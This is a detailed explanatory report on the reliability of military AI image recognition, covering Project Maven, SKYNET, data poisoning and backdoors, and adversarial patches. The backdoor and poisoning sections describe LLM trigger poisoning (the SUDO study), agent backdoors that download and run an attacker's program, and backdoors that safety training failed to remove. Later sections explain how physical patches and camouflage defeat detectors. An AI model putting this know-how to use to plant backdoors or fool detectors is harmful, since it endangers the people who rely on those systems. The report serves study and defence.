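Maven began in 2017 as software for finding objects in drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project, reports that its early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. In a Middle East trial in December 2017, the software was right about 60% of the time after a few days and about 80% after just over a week, according to Defense One (2017). Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats the 80% figure. Engineers had updated the software several times in between, so the higher figure is better evidence of how well they could fit it to one type of drone over one area than of how it would perform elsewhere.

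*Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rates fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. This is the closest published military case to the desert example. It does not prove that the models learned a shortcut, because trees also hide people, and clothing or camera height may have differed.

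The models struggled again in Ukraine in 2022, with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that US staff gathered more satellite images and had the models retrained overnight. The comparison of Maven with human analysts that Military Times quotes comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report and concerned recognising tanks. The bad weather that cut Maven's accuracy so sharply was snow, so retraining had not removed the problem by the time of that test, although nobody has published the test's images or date.

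*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections in every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, if a square kilometre contains 40 vehicles and Maven finds them all, 80% of its detections are right, but in an empty field all of them are wrong. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, claims "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, but such a claim means little without details of the terrain and weather. Manson also says that target recognition on board autonomous drones has not been successful, even after developers adapted Maven's models for it. She attributes much of this to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone.

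These numbers do not form a trend, since some count correct detections and others may count correctly recognised objects, but they do show that accuracy depends heavily on the place. Choosing models by their test scores can also inflate those scores. The same review says the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for Ukraine. If 1,500 models were each right 60% of the time, made independent errors and were each tested on 200 images, the best would score about 71% by luck and would probably drop back to about 60% on new images. How Maven's staff chose their algorithms is not public.

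### Football pitches and map zones

An opponent who knows a model's shortcut can exploit it without altering the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence programme on planted backdoors, calls such a weakness a natural vulnerability and defines it as one or more features of the input that, when altered in a particular way, change the model's answer without changing the true class.

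The researchers illustrate this with a model that sorts aerial images by type of facility. Schools often have a sports field nearby and military bases rarely do, so the model learns to associate sports fields with schools. It may then label a base with a football pitch as a schoolyard, and an enemy could build a pitch to hide a base. This is a thought experiment that the researchers did not test on any model. Training a model to ignore pitches altogether would discard useful evidence, since a football pitch was one of the visible signs that the building in Minab had become a school.

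Their measurements concern other features. They took a vision model, trained it further on a collection of more than a million satellite images from over 200 countries, and reached 67% accuracy across about 60 types of site. Then they checked whether its errors depended on the hour, month, cloud cover or map zone of the image. For images of one class, they compared the error rate *p* in a group of *n* images with the rate *p′* in the remaining *n′*, using

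z = (p − p′) / √( p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

where p* is the error rate of both groups together. A value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance in a single comparison.

For military facilities, the researchers found a *z* of −14.3 when they compared images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock with all others. For map zones between 30 and 60 degrees east, which contain most of the Middle East, *z* was −15.5, and the model made fewer errors there than elsewhere. The error rates almost certainly differ, even though the researchers tried many time windows and zones and reported the most extreme results. But *z* does not give the size of the difference. With error rates around 35%, a *z* of 14 could mean a gap of 30 percentage points between two groups of 1,000 images, or 9 points between two groups of 10,000.

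The two findings may also reflect a single effect. The calculation assumes that hour and place are independent, but many imaging satellites pass over every location at roughly the same local time. If the recorded hours are in Universal Time, images taken at 8 o'clock would mostly come from a particular range of longitudes. Reese and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. An opponent could hardly exploit the map zone without moving the base.

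The researchers also tested traffic-sign recognition models that nobody had tampered with. They computed small patches that made these models misread a sign, and some worked often enough to be worrying, though less reliably than triggers planted on purpose. Natural flaws may also confuse people looking for sabotage. In most rounds of the programme, at least half of the competing teams' detectors wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. The researchers did not establish the cause of these false alarms, so it is unclear whether the flagged models had natural vulnerabilities.

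### Searching for systematic errors automatically

Finding a shortcut usually means looking through a model's mistakes by hand until a pattern appears. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to speed this up with vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together.

They first run the classifier on test images and record which answers are wrong. A vision-language model turns each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar lists. From each list they subtract the average for that class of object, which should leave mostly the surroundings:

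remainder = image − class average ≈ surroundings

Software then sorts the remainders into clusters. A second vision-language model receives ten images from each cluster and describes in five words what they have in common. Many errors in a cluster described as "snow" would suggest that the classifier has trouble with snow.

The team began with photographs of 93 dog breeds, because vision-language models are trained on many pictures of dogs. The classifier was right on 90% of the test images. The method found nine sensible clusters, such as dogs lying on furniture, but 53% of the images fit none of them. Accuracy was lowest, at 71%, in a cluster of only 14 images with cluttered backgrounds and blur. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would score that low or lower on 14 images about 4% of the time by chance, and looking at nine clusters raises the chance of finding at least one such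 result.

A second dog experiment is stronger evidence, because the team knew the right answer in advance. They added artificial rain, snow, motion blur or black areas to the images, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 38%. The method separated the images into three clusters that largely matched the type of damage, regardless of severity, although it grouped rain with snow, and blur with one kind of blackout.

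The military results were weaker. One dataset had 289 vehicle images cropped from three videos from Ukraine, and the classifier's accuracy on the three videos was 81%, 45% and 88%. The clusters mostly matched the three videos, a grouping the team could have found from the file names. The description of the cluster from the worst video did not mention its poor image quality. When the team combined this dataset with public photographs and with recordings from France and Norway, the resulting 2,197 images formed 22 clusters. Most clusters contained images from only one source, and their descriptions overlapped. Alblas and colleagues conclude that the method could speed up manual work but is not ready to replace it.

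Their explanation involves the same flaw that the method is supposed to find. The subtraction works only if each class appears in varied surroundings, so that the surroundings average out. If nearly every image of a troop carrier shows snow, the average for "troop carrier" includes snow, and subtracting it removes the clue the testers need. The military experiments may also have a second weakness, because the team tested the same vision-language model that it used to group the images, so conditions that caused errors in one task would probably have caused errors in the other.

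### SKYNET and the seven couriers

A test can also mislead when it contains almost none of the people or things the model is meant to find. In a programme called SKYNET, the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to identify al-Qaeda couriers from the mobile phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan. NSA slides from around 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015, describe a model that scored people on features such as overnight trips and frequent SIM card changes.

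Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup analysed the slides for Ars Technica in 2016. By their account, the NSA had data on seven known couriers and 100,000 randomly chosen phone users. It trained the model on six of the couriers and checked whether the model could find the seventh. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the model had a false positive rate of 0.18%. Another version reduced the rate to 0.008%.

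Seven cases are too few to set such a threshold. A threshold set at the middle score of seven couriers could plausibly miss anywhere from 18% to 82% of all couriers. The lower false positive rate is just as unreliable, since 0.008% of 100,000 people is eight people.

Among 55 million phone users, a false-positive rate of 0.18% would mean about 99,000 people wrongly flagged, and a rate of 0.008% would mean about 4,400. Grothoff and Porup gave 15,000 for the lower rate because they applied it to Pakistan's whole population. The number of real couriers is unknown, but unless there were thousands, most of the people flagged would be innocent, by the same base-rate arithmetic used for air defence.

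It is also doubtful that the NSA kept its training and test data separate. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that the results would be "ridiculously optimistic" if the NSA had tested the model on records it had trained on. The slides do not show whether it did so with the 100,000 ordinary users. Holding back one courier at a time is a standard method for tiny samples, so Ball's criticism may not apply to the couriers. But Grothoff and Porup point out that the seven couriers came from a known group, while 100,000 people picked from 55 million would rarely know each other. The model could therefore have found the seventh courier through his links to the other six, which would not work for a courier from a different network.

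Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, had the highest score in the slides. He was on a US watch list as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied being. Journalists who interview militants have to travel and make contacts much as couriers do, which may explain his score. If the watch list was wrong about him, its agreement with the model doesn't show that the model was right.

There is little evidence for Grothoff and Porup's suggestion that SKYNET might have contributed to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes. Martin Robbins objected in the Guardian that nothing in the slides linked the program to killings, and they read like a report on an experiment. An intelligence service may also prefer to follow a courier to his superiors than kill him. Zaidan survived and sued the US government, claiming it had put him on a kill list. In 2018 a federal judge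 dismissed his claim because the connection between SKYNET and any such list was speculation. The ruling does not prove there was no connection, and Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, had said in 2014 that the United States kills people based on metadata, meaning records of calls rather than their content. He did not say SKYNET's scores were among the data used.

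## Poisoned training data and backdoors

A model can learn a shortcut by accident, such as associating deserts with tanks. An adversary who can change the training data can plant one deliberately, which is called data poisoning. Some poisoning only makes the model less accurate. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a pattern painted on a vehicle.

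An attacker who only wants a worse model can corrupt the labels in its training data. Random errors are an inefficient way to do this, because a model trained on plenty of data usually performs well despite them. Consistent false labels do more damage, for example if every tank under white netting is labelled a "civilian lorry". But testers will notice the damage as soon as they try the model on correctly labelled pictures of such tanks. A backdoor can go undetected in this test because it leaves the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged.

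### The backdoor objective

Let τ be the trigger and x + τ an image with the trigger added. The attacker wants parameters θ that make this sum small:

L_clean(θ) + λ × L_trigger(θ)

L_clean is the average loss on ordinary images with their true labels. L_trigger is the average loss on images that contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label, such as "civilian". λ sets the weight of the second term. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe the same aim in words: the model should match an unpoisoned one on clean data and give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present.

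The attacker does not have to run the training. If a share *r* of the training images contains the trigger and the false label, the developers' own average loss becomes

(1 − r) × L_clean(θ) + r × L_trigger(θ)

This is the attacker's objective with λ = r / (1 − r), apart from a constant factor. Suppose *r* is 1% and a model that ignores the trigger gives each marked tank a 95% probability of being military. The false label then produces a loss of −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, per marked image, which adds 0.03 to the average loss. Learning the trigger removes nearly all of that added loss without raising the loss on clean images, because none of them contain the pattern, so ordinary training is enough to install the backdoor.

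An ordinary test measures only L_clean. If the trigger occurs by chance in one image in a million, a test with 10,000 images has about a 1% chance of including it, and one failure would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points. A backdoor can even raise the score. When developers randomly split a poisoned dataset into training and test sets, some images with the trigger end up in the test set with their false labels, so the attacker's answer counts as correct.

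Høyheim and colleagues, from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and two universities, planted a backdoor in a small neural network that classifies records of network traffic as benign or malicious. The trigger was an unusual value of "time to live", a counter that limits how far a data packet can travel. They put this value into 1% of the training records and relabelled the malicious ones among them as benign. The trained network recognised 91.34% of malicious records without the trigger but only 5.19% of those with it. Its overall accuracy fell only from 99.29% to 97.79% when the team added the trigger to the test records, because very few of them were malicious.

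### Patches on military vehicles

Poisoning an object detector is harder, because the detector has to find each object in an image as well as classify it. In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO tested such an attack on military images. Their dataset, MilCivVeh, has 1,456 public pictures containing 2,438 objects labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks.

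They then applied a modified version of BadDet, an attack published in 2022. It adds a small square patch to some of the training images and changes the labels in those images to a target class, in this case "military truck". When the patch appears in an image after training, the detector should label every object in that image a military truck. The team attacked two versions of YOLO, a widely used object detector, with patches from 10 to 50 pixels wide. The F1 score in the table combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found, and a perfect score is 100.

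| Detector | Images poisoned | F1 on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 94.2 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0 | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1 | 35.0–52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | 94.9 | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2 | 5.2–10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1 | 17.3–39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7 | 37.1–49.5% |

In the original BadDet experiments, with 30% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded 48.5% of the time on one civilian dataset and 75.7% on another. On MilCivVeh it did worse and was easy to notice, because the F1 score on clean images fell by at least 2.7 points with 20% of the images poisoned and by 18 points or more with 40%.

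The attack may not have created much of a backdoor. Clean images were often misclassified as military trucks at least as frequently as patched images, so the false labels, rather than the patch, probably caused most of the errors. L_clean rose along with the attack's success, as one would expect if the poisoning merely lowered accuracy. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that poisoning attacks on object detectors are still underdeveloped, but they warn that stealthier methods already exist for image classifiers, including some that leave every label correct.

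Their defence, also called AutoDetect, looks for patches before training begins. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder was trained only on ordinary photographs, so it should rebuild an artificial patch badly. The software averages the rebuilding error over every square of 25 by 25 pixels, then compares the image's highest average with the errors on a small set of clean images. For MilCivVeh, 99 clean images were enough.

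The team measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image gets a higher error score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. AutoDetect reached 0.941 on MilCivVeh and 0.965 and 0.970 on two civilian datasets. An existing patch detector, PAD, scored 0.902, 0.633 and 0.725 on the same three datasets.

AutoDetect has a serious weakness with small patches. On one of the civilian datasets, its score fell to 0.527 for patches 15 pixels wide and 0.503 for patches 10 pixels wide, barely better than guessing. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a model, but when they poisoned 30% of the images, their highest success rate, 39.4%, came from a 10-pixel patch. The false labels may have contributed more to that result than the patch did.

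The test sets were also half poisoned, which may make the detector look more practical than it is. On one civilian dataset it was right 95% of the time. If it is equally accurate on clean and poisoned images, then in a set of 10,000 images with 100 poisoned, it would flag 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones. A person can check 590 images much faster than 10,000, so the detector would still be useful. But the team added all its patches digitally, and nobody knows whether the results hold for a printed patch on a real tank.

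### The 250-document study

Language models learn from text gathered across the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a roughly fixed number of documents was enough to poison models of different sizes. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Larger models received proportionally more clean text.

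Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). According to Anthropic, the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is low for fluent text and high for random text. A rise of 50 means noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents.

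Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. Adding more clean text did not dilute the attack, probably because the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so training on it does not undo the association.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

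But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that a user would notice immediately. The study did not test whether its backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German. Models with 13 billion parameters are also small compared with the leading ones. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the result makes such attacks more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

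Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data. Someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make that page longer.

### Extensions in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, some of it poisoned. Then they used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, so it could appear on that company's machines without the attacker doing anything more. When it appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

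With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model did this at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The figures for the two smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and their average scores on general benchmarks were within a point of unpoisoned models' scores.

The 92.7% success rate counts 32 attempts as one, which makes the attack look stronger. The success rate per attempt could be as low as 8%, though an attacker may need only one success. The attack also used 100 million tokens of poison, about 240 times the 420,000 tokens of poison in the 250-document study. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to about 500,000 tokens, the attack on the largest model still sometimes worked. This does not replicate the constant-number result, because all three models trained on the same amount of text.

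The finding that larger models are more vulnerable may not hold generally. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poisoned public discussion posts that led models to favour one name over another without any trigger. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Both results may be right, because learning a mild preference differs from learning a triggered command, and all of these models are small.

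### Looking for backdoors in finished models

A buyer of a finished model often can't inspect its training data. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, designed its TrojAI programme for this situation. From 2020, research teams submitted backdoor detectors to testers, who ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The US standards institute NIST hosted a public leaderboard. The first round used image classifiers, and later rounds added object detectors, reinforcement learning agents, cyber defence models and large language models. The final report, by Reese and colleagues, describes two main ways to detect a backdoor.

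Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. A backdoor that changes 1,000 parameters, for example, would change almost a tenth of the Norwegian traffic model but only one in ten million parameters of a model with 10 billion.

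Trigger inversion works backwards from a wrong answer. For each class *c*, the tester searches for a change δ that minimises

average loss on (x + δ, labelled c) + μ × size of δ

where μ sets how strongly the search prefers small changes. In an invented example with ten classes, nine might require a patch of about 800 pixels before the model gives that answer for most images, while the tenth requires only 30. The tenth class is then the likely target of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues judge this to be arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially for larger models, but it takes a lot of computing. Text is also harder to search than images, because a word cannot change gradually like the brightness of a pixel. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^15 different three-word triggers.

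A small patch that changes a model's answer does not prove sabotage, because clean models can be naturally vulnerable to such patches. False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. Suppose that one in 100 models from suppliers contains a backdoor, and that a detector flags 90% of these but also 10% of clean models. If a buyer rejects every flagged model, about 92% of the rejected models will be clean.

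Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the programme left some problems unsolved. Methods developed for images often failed on language. Attempts to remove a backdoor could reduce the threat, but defenders could not be sure that the model was clean afterwards. The report also describes earlier experiments in which training a language model to behave safely failed to remove a backdoor and sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The report considers traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

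### Removing a backdoor through active paths

Høyheim and colleagues did remove the backdoor from their traffic model, but they had data that contained the trigger. Each node in their network passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. For any one record, the nodes that output zero have no effect, and the rest of the network reduces to a weighted sum:

score = constant + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

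Feature *j* therefore contributes β_j x_j to the decision. A feature's active paths are the connections that still carry a signal from it to the output.

The team calculated these contributions for records that the model had judged benign, and software grouped records with similar contributions. One group contained 3,233 records, all with a maximum time to live of 66. In the original data this value lay between 62 and 64. The team then deleted the connections that the suspicious group typically used between this feature and the first layer. They did not have to retrain the model.

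| Malicious records recognised | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 91.34% | 90.91% |
| One-feature trigger | 5.19% | 90.91% |
| No trigger, second model | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Two-feature trigger, second model | 0.00% | 90.48% |

These results are good, but the case was easy. The model has only about 10,500 weights, the team planted the backdoors itself, and a simple count of the values in the data would have exposed the unusual 66. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a backdoor from a strong but innocent correlation, so an analyst still has to decide whether a feature should have that much influence. A buyer who has the model but no examples of the trigger cannot use the method.

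### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are beyond the reach of any practical test. They consider a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier. The dishonest trainer uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If *f* is the honest model, the trainer delivers a model f′ that works like this:

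f′(x) = the attacker's answer, if x contains a valid signature

f′(x) = f(x), otherwise

A tester who can only try inputs would have to produce a valid signature to see any difference. If a random guess is right with probability 2^−128, finding a valid signature at a billion guesses per second would take about 10^22 years on average. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures in feasible time and that the tester does not look inside the model.

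A second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the model's parameters and training data. It applies to algorithms that transform the input in randomly chosen ways and then learn how to weight the results. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers. The proof that this backdoor is undetectable also relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. It covers only specific algorithms, so it does not show that every deep neural network can hide a backdoor from someone who inspects it.

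For a military user, the signature construction probably threatens software that reads digital files more than it threatens a camera, because an attacker can put an exact sequence of bits into a network packet or a document. But dust, changing light and sensor noise would distort a pattern on a tank before it reached the detector, and this would spoil most signatures.

The attacker in these proofs also controls the training or the finished model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that someone who can only slip falsely labelled examples into the data has less power. If a model can learn the rule for recognising a trigger in training from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the poisoning fails.

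Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attacked models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the trigger mixed all 16 positions using secret weights, both sets of models did no better than chance. The defence works only if someone first supplies examples of the trigger, and Kaneko notes that access to the model's parameters does not by itself provide them.

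A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed this in 2025, and Kaneko calls their approach the natural response when no examples of the trigger are available. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answers follow a linear function with no constant term. The defender picks a random input *r* and calculates

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The model receives two inputs in place of the suspicious input *x*. Each looks random and almost certainly does not contain the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result calculated from its two outputs is wrong at most 2% of the time. But this calculation would not protect a vehicle detector, because whether a picture shows a tank is not a linear function of its pixels.

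### How an attacker could reach a military model

Public datasets give attackers the easiest access to training data. Liezenga and colleagues write that building military recognition systems without public datasets or pretrained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. According to Høyheim and colleagues, an attacker could upload a poisoned dataset to a popular hosting site or imitate the source of a real one. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned web images, would cost around $60. The price is low because the collection stores web addresses instead of the images themselves, so an attacker can buy lapsed addresses and change what they deliver.

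An attacker who gains cheap access to training images may still fail to plant a working backdoor. A military developer might use only a few of those 40,000 images, and the attack on MilCivVeh was still weak with 20% of its images poisoned.

A pretrained model can contain a backdoor that fine-tuning on trusted data may not remove. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning reduced a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter model. After subsequent reinforcement learning, the success rates were 44% and 55%, respectively. A backdoor designed to persist still worked 81% and 74% of the time.

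Contractors have the most control. An enemy could bribe the people who label the data, as Høyheim and colleagues mention, or recruit someone who runs the training. Bribed labellers can supply false examples, but only a person with control over the training or the finished model could plant the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. Recruiting a cleared contractor is harder than buying a web address, so the most powerful attacks are probably also the rarest.

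An enemy may not need access to the dataset to poison it if the other side retrains its detector on images from the field. Suppose the enemy paints a distinctive stripe on civilian lorries for several months. The labellers mark these lorries as civilian, and the updated detector may learn that the stripe means "civilian". The enemy then paints the stripe on its tanks. Every label is correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. Developers could defend against it by testing the detector on images of tanks with the stripe added, but only if they suspect the stripe.

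Researchers planted the backdoors in these experiments, so the results do not show that anyone has used a backdoor in combat. A real case might also be hard to recognise, because a detector that ignored a marked tank would seem to have made an ordinary miss. Investigators would have to find the trigger and show that someone had planted it.

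## Attacks through the inputs of a deployed model

Planting a backdoor requires access to the training data or the model. An enemy without that access still controls much of what a deployed model receives, because the enemy decides how its own vehicles look, how its aircraft fly and what its documents contain. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model get it wrong. A study for the US Air Force, the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), notes that an adversary can attack a system by altering the scene, without using any of the entry points that cyber security normally guards.

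### Many small changes that add up

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + constant

A positive score means "military vehicle". Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker moves each pixel in the direction of its weight's sign, brightening pixels with positive weights and darkening those with negative ones. Each pixel then adds ε times the size of its weight, so the score rises by

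ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Moving every pixel the opposite way lowers the score by the same amount. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels whose weights have an average size of 0.01, the sum in brackets is 100, so a change of 0.05 per pixel, about 13 of the 256 shades, shifts the score by 5. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the formula used for the toy colour detector, an attack that lowers the score from 3 to −2 reduces the probability of a military vehicle from 95% to 12%.

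Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change barely affects the detector's score, because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel out. If an image has 10,000 pixels and every weight has size 0.01, randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 0.05 typically shifts the score by only 0.05, a hundred times less than if the direction of each change were chosen to shift the score the same way. A detector can therefore pass a test on noisy images and still be easy to fool. The ratio between the two shifts is the square root of the number of pixels, so higher-resolution cameras can make it larger.

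Deep networks are not linear, but around any one image many of them behave almost like linear models, such as the Norwegian traffic model described earlier. The attacker can find the local weights with the same calculation that training uses to adjust the parameters and lower the loss. The attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and calculates which way to move each pixel to raise the loss. Because the local weights change as the image changes, many small steps usually work better than one large one. Ordinary training does little to prevent these attacks, since its images contain no such coordinated patterns and the loss function does not reward resisting them.

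### Attackers with and without the model

This calculation requires the model's parameters. An attacker who lacks them can train a substitute model and compute the changes on that. These changes often fool the real model too, probably because models trained on similar data rely on similar features.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, measured how much an attacker's lack of knowledge matters. They attacked a small model that sorted photographs into ten classes, normally with 73% accuracy.

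| What the attacker has | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. Keeping everything secret from the attacker raised accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points, and it rose by just two more when the attacker's substitute model had been trained on blurred images. An enemy who extracted a model from captured equipment would move from the bottom row of the table to the top, but would have gained little by doing so in this experiment.

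The gap may be wider for larger or better-defended models, and Zhang and colleagues warn that results vary from case to case. Their attacker also changed the pixels directly. To do that to a military sensor, an enemy would have to break into the network that carries its images, and could then do more damage in other ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that a real attacker has to change physical objects.

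### Patches seen from the air

An enemy can greatly change some of the pixels in a drone's picture, though it cannot adjust every pixel by a few shades. In the linear example, a patch that covers 500 of the 10,000 pixels and changes each by the full range from black to white also shifts the score by 5.

Researchers compute such a patch by pasting it into many images, running the detector, and adjusting the pattern until the detector's confidence falls. At each step they rotate the patch slightly and vary its brightness and contrast, because a printed copy never looks exactly like the file. They also penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

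Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tried this outdoors with full access to a car detector based on YOLOv3. They tested one pattern on a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof, and another on three strips on the ground around the car. They filmed a street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The table shows how far each pattern lowered the detector's confidence that a car was present.

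| Patch | Random pattern, simulated | Computed pattern, simulated | Computed pattern, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Street, around the car | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

For cars on the street, the strips worked better than the roof sheet in simulation but worse outdoors. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) also found the strips more effective in new simulations, and offers a plausible reason why they did worse outdoors. The strips disturb the car's surroundings, such as road texture and shadows, so a small error in placement or a change of viewing angle can spoil the effect, while a patch on the roof moves with the car. The paper's outdoor results repeat the figures of Du and colleagues, so the outdoor evidence still comes from only one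 experiment, with three cars.

A detector can still report a car after its confidence falls. Suppose it is normally 0.9 confident and reports everything above 0.5. The smallest reduction measured in the car park, for a white car in the sun, would lower its confidence to 0.67, and it would still report the car. The largest, for a blue car in the shade, would lower it to 0.19, and the detector would miss the car.

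In simulations by Woo and Lee, the computed roof patch cut the detector's mean average precision, a score that reflects both missed cars and false detections, from 56% to 6%. A random roof patch cut it to 20%, over 70% of the reduction the computed patch achieved. Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the computed patterns, but their figures support this better for the patches around the car than for the roof patch. Du and colleagues did not print any random patches, so nobody knows how much of the outdoor effect a colourful tarpaulin would have achieved.

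*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a ground-level test with a better comparison. From an approaching car, the detector recognised a person with a confidence above 0.9 when they held blank paper, but failed to recognise them when the paper carried the computed patch. Other physical tests are further from military conditions. For the "real-world" part of *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), the researchers printed their camouflage on 1:24 scale model cars.

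Distance is a further obstacle. In a satellite image with pixels 30 centimetres wide, the roof sheet used by Du and colleagues would cover about four pixels by three, too few to show its pattern. To work at that resolution, a patch would have to be much larger or have a much coarser pattern.

### Camouflage for people and boats

Computed patches are often garish, so they can attract the attention of human observers. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, avoids this by using only the colours of existing camouflage. Software scatters 256 coloured points over the fabric, and each point colours the area nearest to it. The software then moves the points, without changing their colours, until a detector is less likely to find the wearer. In tests on computer-generated people, the detector's average precision was 0.70 with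 random arrangements of one set of colours and 0.26 with the computed arrangements.

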